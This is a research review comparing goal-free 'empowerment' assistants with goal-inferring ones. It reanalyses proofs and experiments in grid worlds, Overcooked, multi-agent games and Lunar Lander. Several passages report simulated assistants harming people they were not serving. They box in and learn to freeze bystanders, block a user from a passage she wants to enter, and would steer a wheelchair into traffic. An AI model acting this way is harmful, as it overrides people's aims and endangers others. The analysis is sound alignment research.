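The third step doesn't follow from the second without an extra argument, which the proof lacks. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One makes left worth 1 and right worth 0, and the other reverses these values. With β = 1, the person makes the better choice 73% of the time, and her choice reveals 0.11 units of information about her reward. Her action is worth 0.73 on average, so the new limit would be $(0.73/e)^2$, or 0.07, which is less than she reveals. This example doesn't refute the theorem, because it breaks the theorem's assumptions.

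Another difficulty is that the guarantee is weakest in the long-horizon limit, which the proof relies on. If her starting point eventually stops mattering, so does any single action. When a whole lifetime's reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, turning left instead of right then changes her total by almost nothing. A noisily rational person with a fixed β would choose nearly at random, and her effective empowerment would approach zero, lowering the floor. A larger β would make her respond to smaller differences, but the floor is also divided by β.

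ESR may still work well. The experiments use γ = 0.9, an average of about ten steps ahead, and whether the method helps over that distance has to be tested.

### Why an average doesn't protect one person

Even if the theorem were flawless, higher empowerment would not guarantee a happier user, because the theorem only sets a minimum for the user's reward. If one assistant gives her an effective empowerment of 0.04 and another gives her 0.01, then with β = 5 the minimum rewards are 0.11 and 0.05, but the second assistant might still bring her a reward of 0.5 and the first only 0.2.

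The other gap comes from averaging over reward functions. Suppose an assistant can either clear the way to rooms A and B and block C, or partly clear the way to all three. The numbers are the person's chances of reaching each room:

| Assistant's action | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear A and B, block C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Partly clear all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

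The first action has the better average but is useless to someone who wants C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* suggests that the distribution could represent uncertainty about one person, the skills she might attempt, or a population of people with different objectives. These readings lead to different judgments of the action. If one person wants different rooms on different days, her gains on A and B can make up for her losses on C, but if different people want the different rooms, the one who wants C always loses.

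An assistant that averages over its beliefs about the goal can make the same mistake, but it can also correct it. Once the person starts walking towards C, the assistant assigns C a higher probability and rates the first action lower. An assistant with fixed, equal weights can't use her movement to correct the mistake in this way.

### Whether these methods really leave out the goal

ESR does learn from the person's walk. Effective empowerment depends on what she does, which depends on what she wants. The paper describes the objective as empowering the person to reach the states she desires rather than all states.

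In one example from its experiments, a simulated human and an assistant play the cooking game Overcooked, where they put onions into pots to make soup. One pot was nearly full and another was empty. The assistant waited until the human had put an onion in the empty pot and then added one there too, even though the other pot was closer to being ready. A goal-inferring assistant that had worked out which pot the human meant to fill might have done the same.

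The proof of the theorem supports this too. Over a long horizon, the human's actions predict the future only by revealing her reward function, so an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would make her actions more informative about what she wants.

ESR can still reasonably be called goal-free, because it has no set of candidate goals, stores no probabilities for goals and never has to judge whether the person's behavior is sensible. Suppose someone sometimes uses the stairs and sometimes the elevator. A goal-inferring assistant has to explain the difference as a preference, a mistake or a habit, and her behavior alone can't show which it is. ESR only requires that her choices lead to different futures, and its objective then favors making both choices more effective. The drawback is that it does the same for choices she regrets.

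Empower, the method that trains a coding assistant to write only predictable text, raises the question in a sharper form. Ellis and colleagues write that it doesn't make assumptions about the human's goal or try to infer it. But predicting what a programmer will type involves her goals, whether or not the model represents them separately. The probability of the next piece of text is an average over goals:

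$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{text so far})\,P(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}, g)$$

Suppose that, given the code so far, there is a 40% chance that the programmer wants the lowest price in a list. Half of the programmers who want that would sort the list next, and nobody else would. A perfect predictor would then give sorting a probability of 20%. If the programmer had named her function `find_cheapest`, the 40% would be higher, and so would the 20%. A good language model produces the right probability without listing the goals, but that probability reflects the same evidence that a goal-inferring assistant would use.

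Ellis and colleagues can fairly reply that Empower uses this evidence differently. A goal-inferring assistant might infer that the lowest price is the most likely goal and write the rest of the program. Empower learns to stop when the next piece of text becomes hard to predict, which often happens when people with different goals would write different things. It therefore completes what most plausible goals have in common. Ellis and colleagues also describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward, so they don't claim to have eliminated the reward from the problem.

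One way to test whether a method is goal-free is to change the person's goal, keep her surroundings and abilities the same, and see whether the assistant still acts the same way. The assistant that frees a trapped person on a grid passes until she moves, because it gives the same help whichever way she wants to go. ESR fails after training with her, and Empower fails once she has typed something that reflects her purpose. The spacecraft copilot also fails, because it can pick up the landing site from the player's inputs. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues called that setup a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented help.

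All of these methods are goal-free in the narrow sense that their objectives contain no explicit estimate of this person's goal. ESR and Empower are not goal-free if the term also means ignoring evidence about the goal, and no method is if it means making no assumptions about which outcomes matter. A good result for ESR or Empower is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can do without information about goals, because it may show only that the assistant doesn't have to store that information as a list.

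### When people want fewer options

People often give up options to get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. Its example is a family that wants a child. Parents have far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but we wouldn't want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

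Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a couple can choose among eight destinations (3 bits), but could choose between only two (1 bit) if they had a baby. An assistant rewarded 0.1 per bit of the couple's empowerment would lose 0.2 at every step after the birth, a discounted total of 2 with γ = 0.9. Other things being equal, it would give up any other reward worth less than 2 to keep them childless. A spacecraft copilot that hovers instead of landing has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a lander on the ground has nowhere else to go.

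The assistant's advice depends on which futures its designer chooses to count. A designer could object that the count leaves out things parents can do and a childless couple can't, such as teaching a daughter to swim, and including them may well reverse the result. But the designer would then have to decide how many kinds of swimming lesson, and how many beaches, to count as separate futures.

Effective empowerment partly addresses this problem. If the couple go to the same lake every summer, their choice of destination carries no information about the future, so losing the other seven doesn't lower their effective empowerment. It doesn't help a couple who like to travel but have decided to stop.

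The designer can also reduce the reward for empowerment, or prevent the assistant from interfering with such decisions. Either change limits the damage, but also limits how much the assistant can do for the couple. Goal inference has an advantage here, because people who are about to close off options usually show clear signs of it beforehand. If a couple has painted the spare room and bought a crib, the assistant can easily infer that they plan to have a child.

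### A risky way to cross the street

The NeurIPS reviewer who called the spacecraft copilot partly goal-oriented also questioned the variance measure in its reward, asking what a wheelchair would do if it used this measure to empower its occupant near a busy road. An occupant who sets off at a pedestrian crossing almost certainly reaches the other side. If she crosses elsewhere, many different things might happen, and the measure could wrongly count this variation as control.

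Suppose the road is 10 meters wide and the occupant stays put half the time and crosses half the time. At the crossing, she ends up at her starting point or directly opposite, and the variance of her position is 25. Farther down the road she has to dodge traffic, so when she crosses, she ends up 10 or 20 meters to the left or right of where she was aiming, with all four places equally likely. The variance there is 150, so the wheelchair would take her there instead of to the crossing.

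Exact empowerment wouldn't make this mistake, but it wouldn't prefer the crossing either. In both places she has two choices, and her choice can always be identified from where she ends up, so each place is worth 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's measure also gives 1 bit for both places if ζ = 1 and each end point is a possible goal. With ζ = 2, the crossing is still worth 1 bit but the traffic only 0.32, because she can't choose which of the four end points she reaches there. An assistant needs some preference for reliability to get this case right, and the usual definition of empowerment doesn't include one.

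Du and colleagues answered the reviewers with an additional experiment that used the variance measure on their grid. The reviewer who had brought up the street case found the answers mostly convincing and raised the paper's score, but the grid has no traffic, so the experiment did not test that case. Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's environments, having more reachable states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal, and asked about environments with hazards. Without hazards, an assistant can maximize variance for a long time before anyone notices that this differs from helping.

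### Helping one person at another's expense

So far the person has been alone with the assistant. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) added a bystander who moves around in the same space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help.

Their grids contain walls, movable boxes and two simulated people who know their own goals and plan paths to them. Each person has to reach a star, and in some grids they have to pick up a key first. The two don't compete, since each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the star at once. But they can't walk through each other, and each grid has a narrow hallway.

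Yang and colleagues trained assistants with four goal-free objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance measure, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of her future state. They compared these assistants with one that acts at random. They counted a bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with the random one.

They tried four sets of powers for the assistant:

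- In one grid, it could push and pull boxes next to it. It pushed a box into the hallway and left it there, which shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had simply stepped aside.
- In another grid it could only push, so it could make changes that it couldn't undo. It helped the user less than before but harmed the bystander to a similar degree.
- An assistant without a body, which could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander.
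- When the assistant without a body could also freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so, and did it more often as training went on.

The harm was statistically significant for all four objectives in all four grids. The assistant's reward did not refer to the bystander, but freezing her probably increased it because a person who stands still is less likely to get in the user's way.

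To check whether the result depended on where the goals were, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid with the key and the star in different places. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

That very high rate isn't an estimate for homes or hospitals, because all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues designed the layout by hand, started the user trapped in a corner to sharpen the contrast, and say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. They also estimated the user's influence as if she moved at random, so the experiments don't test ESR, which learns from what the user does.

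An appendix to the later version gives a condition for this kind of harm. Call an action a tradeoff if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount $\delta_B$. If the trained assistant takes such actions η more times than a reference assistant does, the bystander loses at least $\eta\,\delta_B$, and she is worse off overall if that loss exceeds everything she gains from the assistant's other behavior. For example, if blocking the hallway lowers her empowerment by 2 units and the assistant does it an average of 0.6 more times per game, she loses at least 1.2 units, and other gains of up to 0.5 wouldn't make up for it. We can use this condition to decide which quantities to measure, but not to estimate how often real places contain such tradeoffs.

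A goal-inferring assistant that optimizes only for its user could also harm bystanders. It would block the hallway if that saved the user a step. But it would have a reason to do so less often than a goal-free assistant. Once it has inferred that the user wants the star, putting a box in the hallway usually doesn't help her, whereas a goal-free assistant gains from every extra option it can give her, including ones she will never use.

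### Measuring several people's power at once

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked better than Yang and colleagues expected. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had done harm, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest.

The user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served only her, and the bystander's was significantly higher (p < 0.001 for both). In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in more detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The researchers doubt that the method would extend easily to many bystanders, since the assistant has to know what each of them can do. They suggest combining empowerment with social norms or with inferences about people's general goals.

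A sum also allows large sacrifices. Suppose blocking a hallway raises the user from 2 bits to 4 and cuts the bystander from 3 bits to 1. The total is 5 either way, so the assistant has no reason to leave the hallway open. Heitzig and Potham designed a different way of combining people's power, which gives more weight to those who have little:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and ξ sets how strongly $P$ penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, blocking the hallway lowers $P$ from 1.42 to 0.83. When the bystander is cut to a single bit, $P$ can't rise above 1 even if the user gains a thousand bits instead of two, so no benefit to her could justify blocking the hallway.

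This rule treats everyone alike, so an assistant that someone bought for her own use would often help somebody else instead. That might be right in a hospital, if the user is a nurse and the bystander is a patient who can't get out of bed, but it would be odd behavior for a coding assistant. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked out the consequences in stylized situations and left tests to a companion paper, so there is no result to compare with those from the 106 grids.

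Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what people actually want, because they think that goals keep changing and that nobody can identify them reliably. But the robot still needs a lot of knowledge about people. To calculate whether someone could reach a goal, it needs a model of how she would act if she had that goal. The model in their 2025 paper combines habits and social norms with noisily rational choice, and assumes that each person plans for the worst the robot might do within its commitments. They say this last assumption isn't meant to be realistic, and that they chose it to give the robot a reason to make promises and keep its buttons properly labeled.

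Goal inference also relies on a model of how people act given their goals, and in both approaches the model can be wrong in the same ways. A robot with such a model could use Bayes' rule to infer which goals fit the person's behavior so far. Heitzig and Potham deliberately don't use that information. Their robot therefore can't become confident of the wrong goal, but it also has to treat door A and door C alike even when the person is standing in front of C with her hand on the handle.

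## Direct comparisons with simulated humans

Some researchers have tested goal-free assistants on the same task as assistants that infer the goal or already know it, using a program to simulate the person. This lets the researchers repeat a trial hundreds of times and always know the true goal. But the program reacts only in the ways its designers programmed, which affects some of the results.

### Freeing a trapped person on a grid

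Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on their grid of heavy blocks. The simulated person heads straight for her goal whenever she can move. The assistant can push any block into an adjacent free space, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one scenario the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other she starts at the center with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

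The goal-inferring assistant considered either every cell or only two cells as possible goals. The two-cell version was tested both with the true goal included and with it missing. The experiments also used two versions of empowerment, the number of distinct end positions and the variance measure later used for the spacecraft. The step counts are averages over successful trials only.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Center: success | Center: steps |
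|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, by variance | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short, correct list of goals, inference was as reliable as empowerment and, at the center, almost twice as fast. When the list was missing the goal or was very long, inference failed about half the time at the center, where empowerment never failed. A success rate near 50% over 100 trials has a standard error of five percentage points, so the experiment can't show which of those two lists is worse, but the gap between inference's 50% and empowerment's 100% is much too large to be chance.

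The step counts are harder to interpret because the averages probably exclude failed trials. At the center, inference took an average of 2.27 steps with every cell on the list and 2.57 with the short, correct list. The longer list is unlikely to have made inference faster. More likely, the trials that would have taken longest were among the 50% that failed.

A single score can combine speed and failure if a failed trial earns 0 and a successful one earns 1, discounted at γ = 0.9 per step. The next table applies this score to the published averages, assuming every successful trial took the average number of steps.

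| Assistant | Corner | Center |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the goal | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Inference, two candidates, goal missing | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Empowerment, by counting | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment, by variance | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Oracle | 0.72 | 0.91 |

At the center, empowerment clearly beats inference with a bad list. In the corner, its advantage disappears, and the variance measure does worse than every version of inference. For a more patient person, with γ = 0.99, empowerment by counting is ahead again in the corner, at 0.96 against 0.87 for inference over every cell. Even within this experiment, the better method depends on where the person starts and how patient she is.

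### Why the inferring assistant got stuck

In the failed trials, the person waited beside a block that covered her goal, and the assistant learned nothing more about the goal before time ran out. The oracle could push the same blocks and never failed, so the failures must have come from the inferring assistant's beliefs or from how it acted on them.

The decision rule may explain the first mistake. Suppose the assistant considers 24 cells equally likely to be the goal. Pushing a block onto one of them then has about a 4% chance of covering the goal. If covering the goal wastes most of the 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 40 steps, far more than a push could save in a task that takes about five. An assistant that weighed this loss would look for a safer push, but it couldn't avoid all risk, because each push puts a block on some cell that might be the goal.

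But covering the goal does serious harm only if the assistant never uncovers it, and here that failure seems to come from the assistant's beliefs. A person whose goal was open would walk to it, so someone who stands still next to a block probably wants what is underneath. Suppose she would stand still on 90% of steps if her goal were under the block, and on 5% if it were anywhere else. Each step of waiting then multiplies the odds that her goal is under the block by 18, so two steps raise them from 23 to 1 against to about 14 to 1 in favor. The assistant could then push the block away.

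An assistant learns nothing from a person's waiting only if its model of people makes waiting about equally likely whatever they want. If the assistant's list of possible goals has only two cells and the true goal is neither, her waiting can't reveal that goal, but it would still be a sign that the list is wrong.

The paper by Du and colleagues doesn't give enough detail to tell exactly what went wrong. One NeurIPS reviewer quoted its statement that the baseline assistant updates the likelihood of each goal after each human action, and asked exactly how. The published version keeps that description without giving the probabilities the assistant assigned to the person's actions or the rule that turned its beliefs into a push. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every assistant that infers goals would necessarily get stuck as this one did.

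The task also requires little knowledge of the goal. In the corner, an assistant that had only wrong goals on its list still succeeded in 92% of trials, because it mainly has to let the person out, and she can then walk to her goal herself. An assistant that pushed blocks around at random might also do well, given 1,000 steps, because it would eventually free her and wouldn't leave a block on her goal forever. Du and colleagues didn't test one, so it is hard to say how impressive a success rate of 100% is.

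### The same task with more blocks

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks on a five-by-five grid. It compares five assistants: ESR, AvE, the goal-inferring assistant of Du and colleagues, one that uses IQ-Learn to recover a reward function, and one that acts at random. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually earned about the same reward, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The two goal-inferring assistants also failed on all but the easiest version.

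The experiment didn't increase the number of possible goals, so this result may not support the claim that inference scales poorly. Two blocks can occupy 25 cells in 300 ways, and ten blocks in about 3.3 million, but the goal could be in at most 25 cells in both cases. AvE, which keeps no list of goals, also failed on the same grids. The methods probably had trouble with the much larger number of situations, which makes it harder both to predict the effects of a push and to learn a good policy.

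The result for AvE doesn't necessarily contradict the perfect scores that Du and colleagues reported, since their scenarios had no more than four blocks. The experiments may also have used different versions of AvE. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes AvE as estimating empowerment from the variance of simulated outcomes, and the variance measure was 40% to 68% slower than counting on the original grid. If the newer experiments used variance, they don't show how ESR compares with the stronger counting version.

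Two further tests help explain why ESR works. An assistant that considered only the person's influence at the current step (γ = 0) did far worse than one with γ = 0.9, so some useful pushes must help only at later steps. ESR also did worse when its networks didn't receive the assistant's own action, especially on grids with many blocks. Without that information, the networks can't distinguish changes caused by the person from changes caused by the assistant.

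### Cooking together

The paper's other experiments use the cooking game Overcooked. A network trained to imitate recorded behavior played the human, and the assistants received an image of the kitchen as input. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
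| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR came first in all three layouts. Its lead over the random assistant was largest in Cramped Room, at 22 points, and smallest in Coordination Ring, at 2.4 points. The Cramped Room results used 15 training runs, while the Coordination Ring results used only 5.

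Reward inference was a weak baseline. It did about as well as a random assistant in Coordination Ring, only slightly better in Asymmetric Advantages, and 30 points worse in Cramped Room, where AvE did even worse. Ingredients and dishes have to pass through a narrow corridor in that kitchen, so an assistant that stands in the wrong place can hold up all the cooking, while a random assistant keeps moving.

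Overcooked also has essentially one goal, to prepare and serve dishes, which a designer could write down in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether IQ-Learn can reconstruct one reward function from behavior in a visually complex game well enough for another agent to learn from it. It doesn't test whether inference can handle many goals.

The paper reports no oracle, meaning an assistant trained on the game's real reward, so the low scores could be due to either the reward that IQ-Learn recovered or the training method. If an oracle had scored 150 in Cramped Room, the recovered reward would be the likely problem, and ESR's 91 would look less impressive. If it had scored only 60, the training method would be the problem, because even perfect knowledge of the reward wouldn't have produced a good assistant.

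ESR was also tested with the simulated human it had practiced with, and the paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently.

### Assistants trained on the true reward

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their choice-maximizing assistants with supervised ones, which received the leader's true reward during training. They didn't include an assistant that infers the reward. They argued that inverse reinforcement learning needs expert demonstrations, and that an expert leader's behavior would depend on what the assistant does, which isn't known before the assistant is trained.

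This objection is reasonable for methods that recover a reward from finished demonstrations, but it applies less well to an assistant that starts with a list of goals and updates it while the leader acts, as in the experiment with the trapped person. Such an assistant needs a model of how people pursue goals, but Franzmeyer and colleagues already assume that the leader is noisily rational.

In one of the games, two players have to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it, so the leader can do little alone. The leader scored 94.3% with a cooperative partner and 4.0% with a random one. An assistant that maximized the leader's immediate choice eventually did about as well as the supervised assistant, although it received no reward for apples.

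In a game of tag, three pursuers chase the leader and three assistants try to protect her. The table shows how many times per game the pursuers caught her.

| Assistants | Times caught |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 ± 0.56 |
| Random | 7.12 ± 1.08 |
| Supervised | 6.94 ± 1.13 |
| Supervised, with a penalty for leaving the field | 6.80 ± 1.37 |
| Choice-maximizing | 2.87 ± 0.96 |

The choice-maximizing assistants did much better than the supervised assistants, which received the true reward. Knowing the reward can't make the best possible assistant worse, so the difference must come from training. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the supervised assistants had too little to learn from, because they received a large penalty only when a pursuer caught the leader. The measure of choice changes at every step, so an assistant can learn immediately whether it has improved the leader's position.

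The supervised assistants had barely learned to help, so they were not an oracle in the sense of showing the best attainable result. Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted the game, for example by slowing two of the pursuers, so that differences between methods would appear in less than 24 hours of training, and the supervised assistants might have improved with more time. The experiment does show that a goal-free measure can be easier to learn from than the true objective. Such a measure could also help a goal-inferring assistant, since a designer could add it to the assistant's reward.

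In another, non-spatial task, an assistant receives one unit each of three resources, X, Y and Z, at each step and distributes them between two consumers. One consumer tries to take X or Y with equal probability, and the other tries to take Y or Z. Neither can store more than one unit of each resource. An attempt fails if the consumer doesn't have that resource.

With random distribution, 33.6% of attempts failed, compared with 8.1% for the supervised assistant and 7.1% to 8.2% for the four choice-maximizing versions. All five assistants did about as well as possible. The best plan is to give X to the first consumer, Z to the second, and Y to whichever of them has run out. Sometimes both use up their Y at once and the assistant can replace only one, so in the long run one attempt in twelve (8.3%) fails. The small differences between the assistants probably come from chance and from the games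 lasting only ten steps.

The choice-maximizing assistant learned how to distribute the resources by watching which ones the consumers used up. It had no explicit estimate of their preferences, but giving a consumer a resource it never uses doesn't increase its choices. An assistant that inferred preferences from the same observations would have reached the same plan, so this task can't show which approach is better.

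### How far ahead the assistant looks

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used two small grids to study when their method fails. In one, the leader can reach an apple only if the assistant stands on a switch that holds a door open. In the other, the apple is at the end of a dead-end passage, and the leader can reach it unless the assistant stands in the entrance.

They ran AvE on both grids with look-aheads from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door with a look-ahead of 2, 3, 4 or 5, and kept the passage clear with a look-ahead of 1 or 2. Only a look-ahead of 2 worked on both grids, whereas the original AvE program uses 10. Their own assistant also blocked the passage when it combined a short look-ahead with a high discount factor. A leader in a dead end has few places to go, so the assistant could raise her measured choice by keeping her out, even though she wanted to go in.

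Goal inference should have an advantage here, because a leader who keeps trying to enter the passage gives clear evidence that she wants something inside. A goal-free assistant that measures her options by where she can go may treat her attempt to enter as a reason to block her.

Choosing the assistant's look-ahead by seeing whether the leader gets the apple uses knowledge of the goal. So does tuning the weight on empowerment by checking how often a task succeeds. The finished assistant doesn't estimate the goal, but it was tuned by someone who knew the goal. A comparison is fairer if both methods are tuned on some tasks and tested on others.

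### Adding empowerment to an existing assistant

Du and colleagues also tested their spacecraft copilot with simulated pilots before trying it with people. They trained a pilot that knew the landing site, then gave it four handicaps. For each pilot, the table shows the percentage of successful landings without a copilot, with an ordinary copilot, and with a copilot that also received the variance bonus. Each figure with a copilot is the pilot's best result with any of the copilots they had trained, averaged over ten runs.

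| Pilot | Alone | Ordinary copilot | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers only sideways | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Both copilots can infer something about the landing site, so the results show only what empowerment adds to inference. The empowerment bonus helped most with the pilot that often took wrong actions, whose inputs are misleading evidence about the landing site. It didn't help with the pilot that repeated its actions, but the ordinary copilot already assisted that pilot well.

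This pattern fits the idea that empowerment is most useful when evidence about the goal is poor, but four pilots are too few to establish it. The bonus's weight was also tuned, which gave it an advantage because the ordinary copilot had no corresponding setting.

In a newer programming study, Ellis and colleagues found that assistants trained with Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example text, but not to work out what the programmer wants or to stop when it is unsure. The comparison therefore supports training an assistant to hand back control, but it doesn't show how Empower would compare with an assistant that tracked possible goals and stopped when they called for different code.

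### Effects on a bystander

The revised version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares a goal-free assistant, which maximizes the user's empowerment, with a goal-directed one, which receives a reward for helping the user reach her goal. The comparison uses 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. As before, a user and a bystander share each grid, but now a new goal appears whenever either reaches hers.

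Yang and colleagues call the second assistant "goal inference", but according to an appendix, it can observe the user's goal. It is therefore closer to an oracle, and its results can't show what happens when an assistant guesses the wrong goal.

The table gives the percentage of grids in which each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a random assistant did. There were 100 grids for each set of powers.

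| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but those in the last two are (p < 0.01). More powerful assistants got in other people's way more when they knew the user's goal, although knowing it should give them less reason to.

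Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant already allows for the bystander's movements, because its empowerment estimate simulates a bystander who moves at random. The goal-directed assistant may treat her movements as interference with the user's progress and freeze her to prevent it. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, so the goal-directed assistant had no reason to free her. The empowerment assistant had some reason to open the corner, since it was another place the user could go.

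The experiments also included a case in which knowing the goal prevented harm. An empowerment assistant that could only push boxes stepped onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the game. The goal-directed assistant didn't do this, probably because it had work to do elsewhere.

The percentages count even the smallest drops in empowerment. If training an assistant had no real effect on bystanders, random variation alone would produce a drop in about half of the grids, so most of the rates between 43% and 61% are hard to distinguish from no effect. The 96% rate clearly indicates harm, while the 27% and 31% rates suggest that the empowerment assistant left the bystander better off more often than worse off. By contrast, every goal-free objective harmed the bystander in the hand-designed grids in the earlier version of the paper.

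The experiment provides little evidence about which assistant is more useful to its user. Yang and colleagues plot the user's reward for only four grids, which they selected because the bystander lost the most there. If the goal-directed assistant helped the user much more across all 400 grids, a designer might keep it and remove its power to freeze people.

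## Comparisons with human participants

A limited search found no study in which people used a goal-free assistant and a goal-inferring one on the same task, though both kinds have been tested with people. The two main studies of empowerment with people made other comparisons. In a spacecraft game, Du and colleagues added an empowerment bonus to a copilot that already had an incentive to infer where the player wanted to land. In a programming test, Ellis and colleagues compared their Empower assistant with a language model that lacked the Empower training and made longer suggestions.

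### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49 to play Lunar Lander. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a falling spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard enough that even a simulated pilot that could see the landing site and had no handicap landed successfully only 58% of the time.

Their copilot builds on one that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed for the same game. It estimates the value of each of the six possible actions, rules out those that fall too far below the best one, and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the player's. Suppose the worst action scores 0, the best scores 10, and the cutoff is 6. The copilot would carry out a player's choice that scores 7, but would replace one that scores 3 with the closest action that meets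 the cutoff.

Each participant practiced for 25 games, then played 50 with an ordinary copilot and 50 with a copilot that also received the variance bonus. The researchers balanced the order of the two copilots and didn't tell participants how they differed. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus (p < 0.0001).

The survey results were weaker. Participants rated each copilot on seven statements, and with seven tests there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Du and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by seven. Only one difference remained significant. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus "made parts of the task easier" (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also reported more control over the lander, 4.7 compared with 3.6, but the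 corrected p-value was 0.175. When participants compared the two copilots directly, the most common answer was the strongest possible preference for the one with the bonus. The average was only 4.9, though, with a standard deviation of 2, so some participants must have preferred the other copilot.

Before anyone played, each copilot had practiced for 500 games with a simulated pilot that often repeats its last action. In the earlier simulations, the bonus helped every pilot except this one. If Du and colleagues had tested the bonus with that pilot alone, they might have dropped it and missed an effect that nearly doubled people's success.

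The copilots were supposed to keep learning while people played. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues doubted that 50 games could teach a copilot much after 500 games with a simulated pilot. The reviewer suggested comparing the copilots before and after they had played with people, but the published paper doesn't include that comparison. Participants tended to agree that both copilots improved over time, but they may have been noticing their own improvement.

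### The copilot that Du and colleagues left out

Neither copilot was goal-free, since both earned a reward for landing at the player's site. A reviewer pointed this out and asked why the reward included landing if the method was meant to be goal-agnostic. The likely reason is that rewarding only variance would give a copilot little incentive to land.

Du and colleagues tuned the weight on the bonus by counting landings with simulated pilots. The tuning is less of a problem in the study with people than in the simulations, because they fixed the weight before participants played.

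The comparison also lacks a copilot that infers the landing site explicitly, although Reddy and colleagues had already built one for this game. They tested three ways for a copilot to use the player's inputs:

- It could receive the latest input directly and learn what to do with it, with no separate estimate of the goal.
- A second neural network, trained on recorded games, could predict the landing site from the inputs so far.
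- It could infer the site with Bayes' rule, using a model of how a noisily rational pilot would fly to each site.

With the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, Bayesian inference worked best and the raw inputs worst, though the size of the advantage depended on how readily the copilot overrode the pilot. Reddy and colleagues explained that this pilot behaves enough like an ideal one for the inference to be accurate. They recommended Bayesian inference when a designer has an approximately correct model of the user. They didn't test Bayesian inference with people, whose mistakes may fit the model less well, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten the 33% that participants achieved with the empowerment bonus.

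Du and colleagues also didn't report how often participants landed without a copilot. Reddy and colleagues did, for 12 people who played 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot that had no empowerment bonus. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Their success rates with it ranged from about 30% to 80%, well above the 17% that Du and colleagues found for their ordinary copilot.

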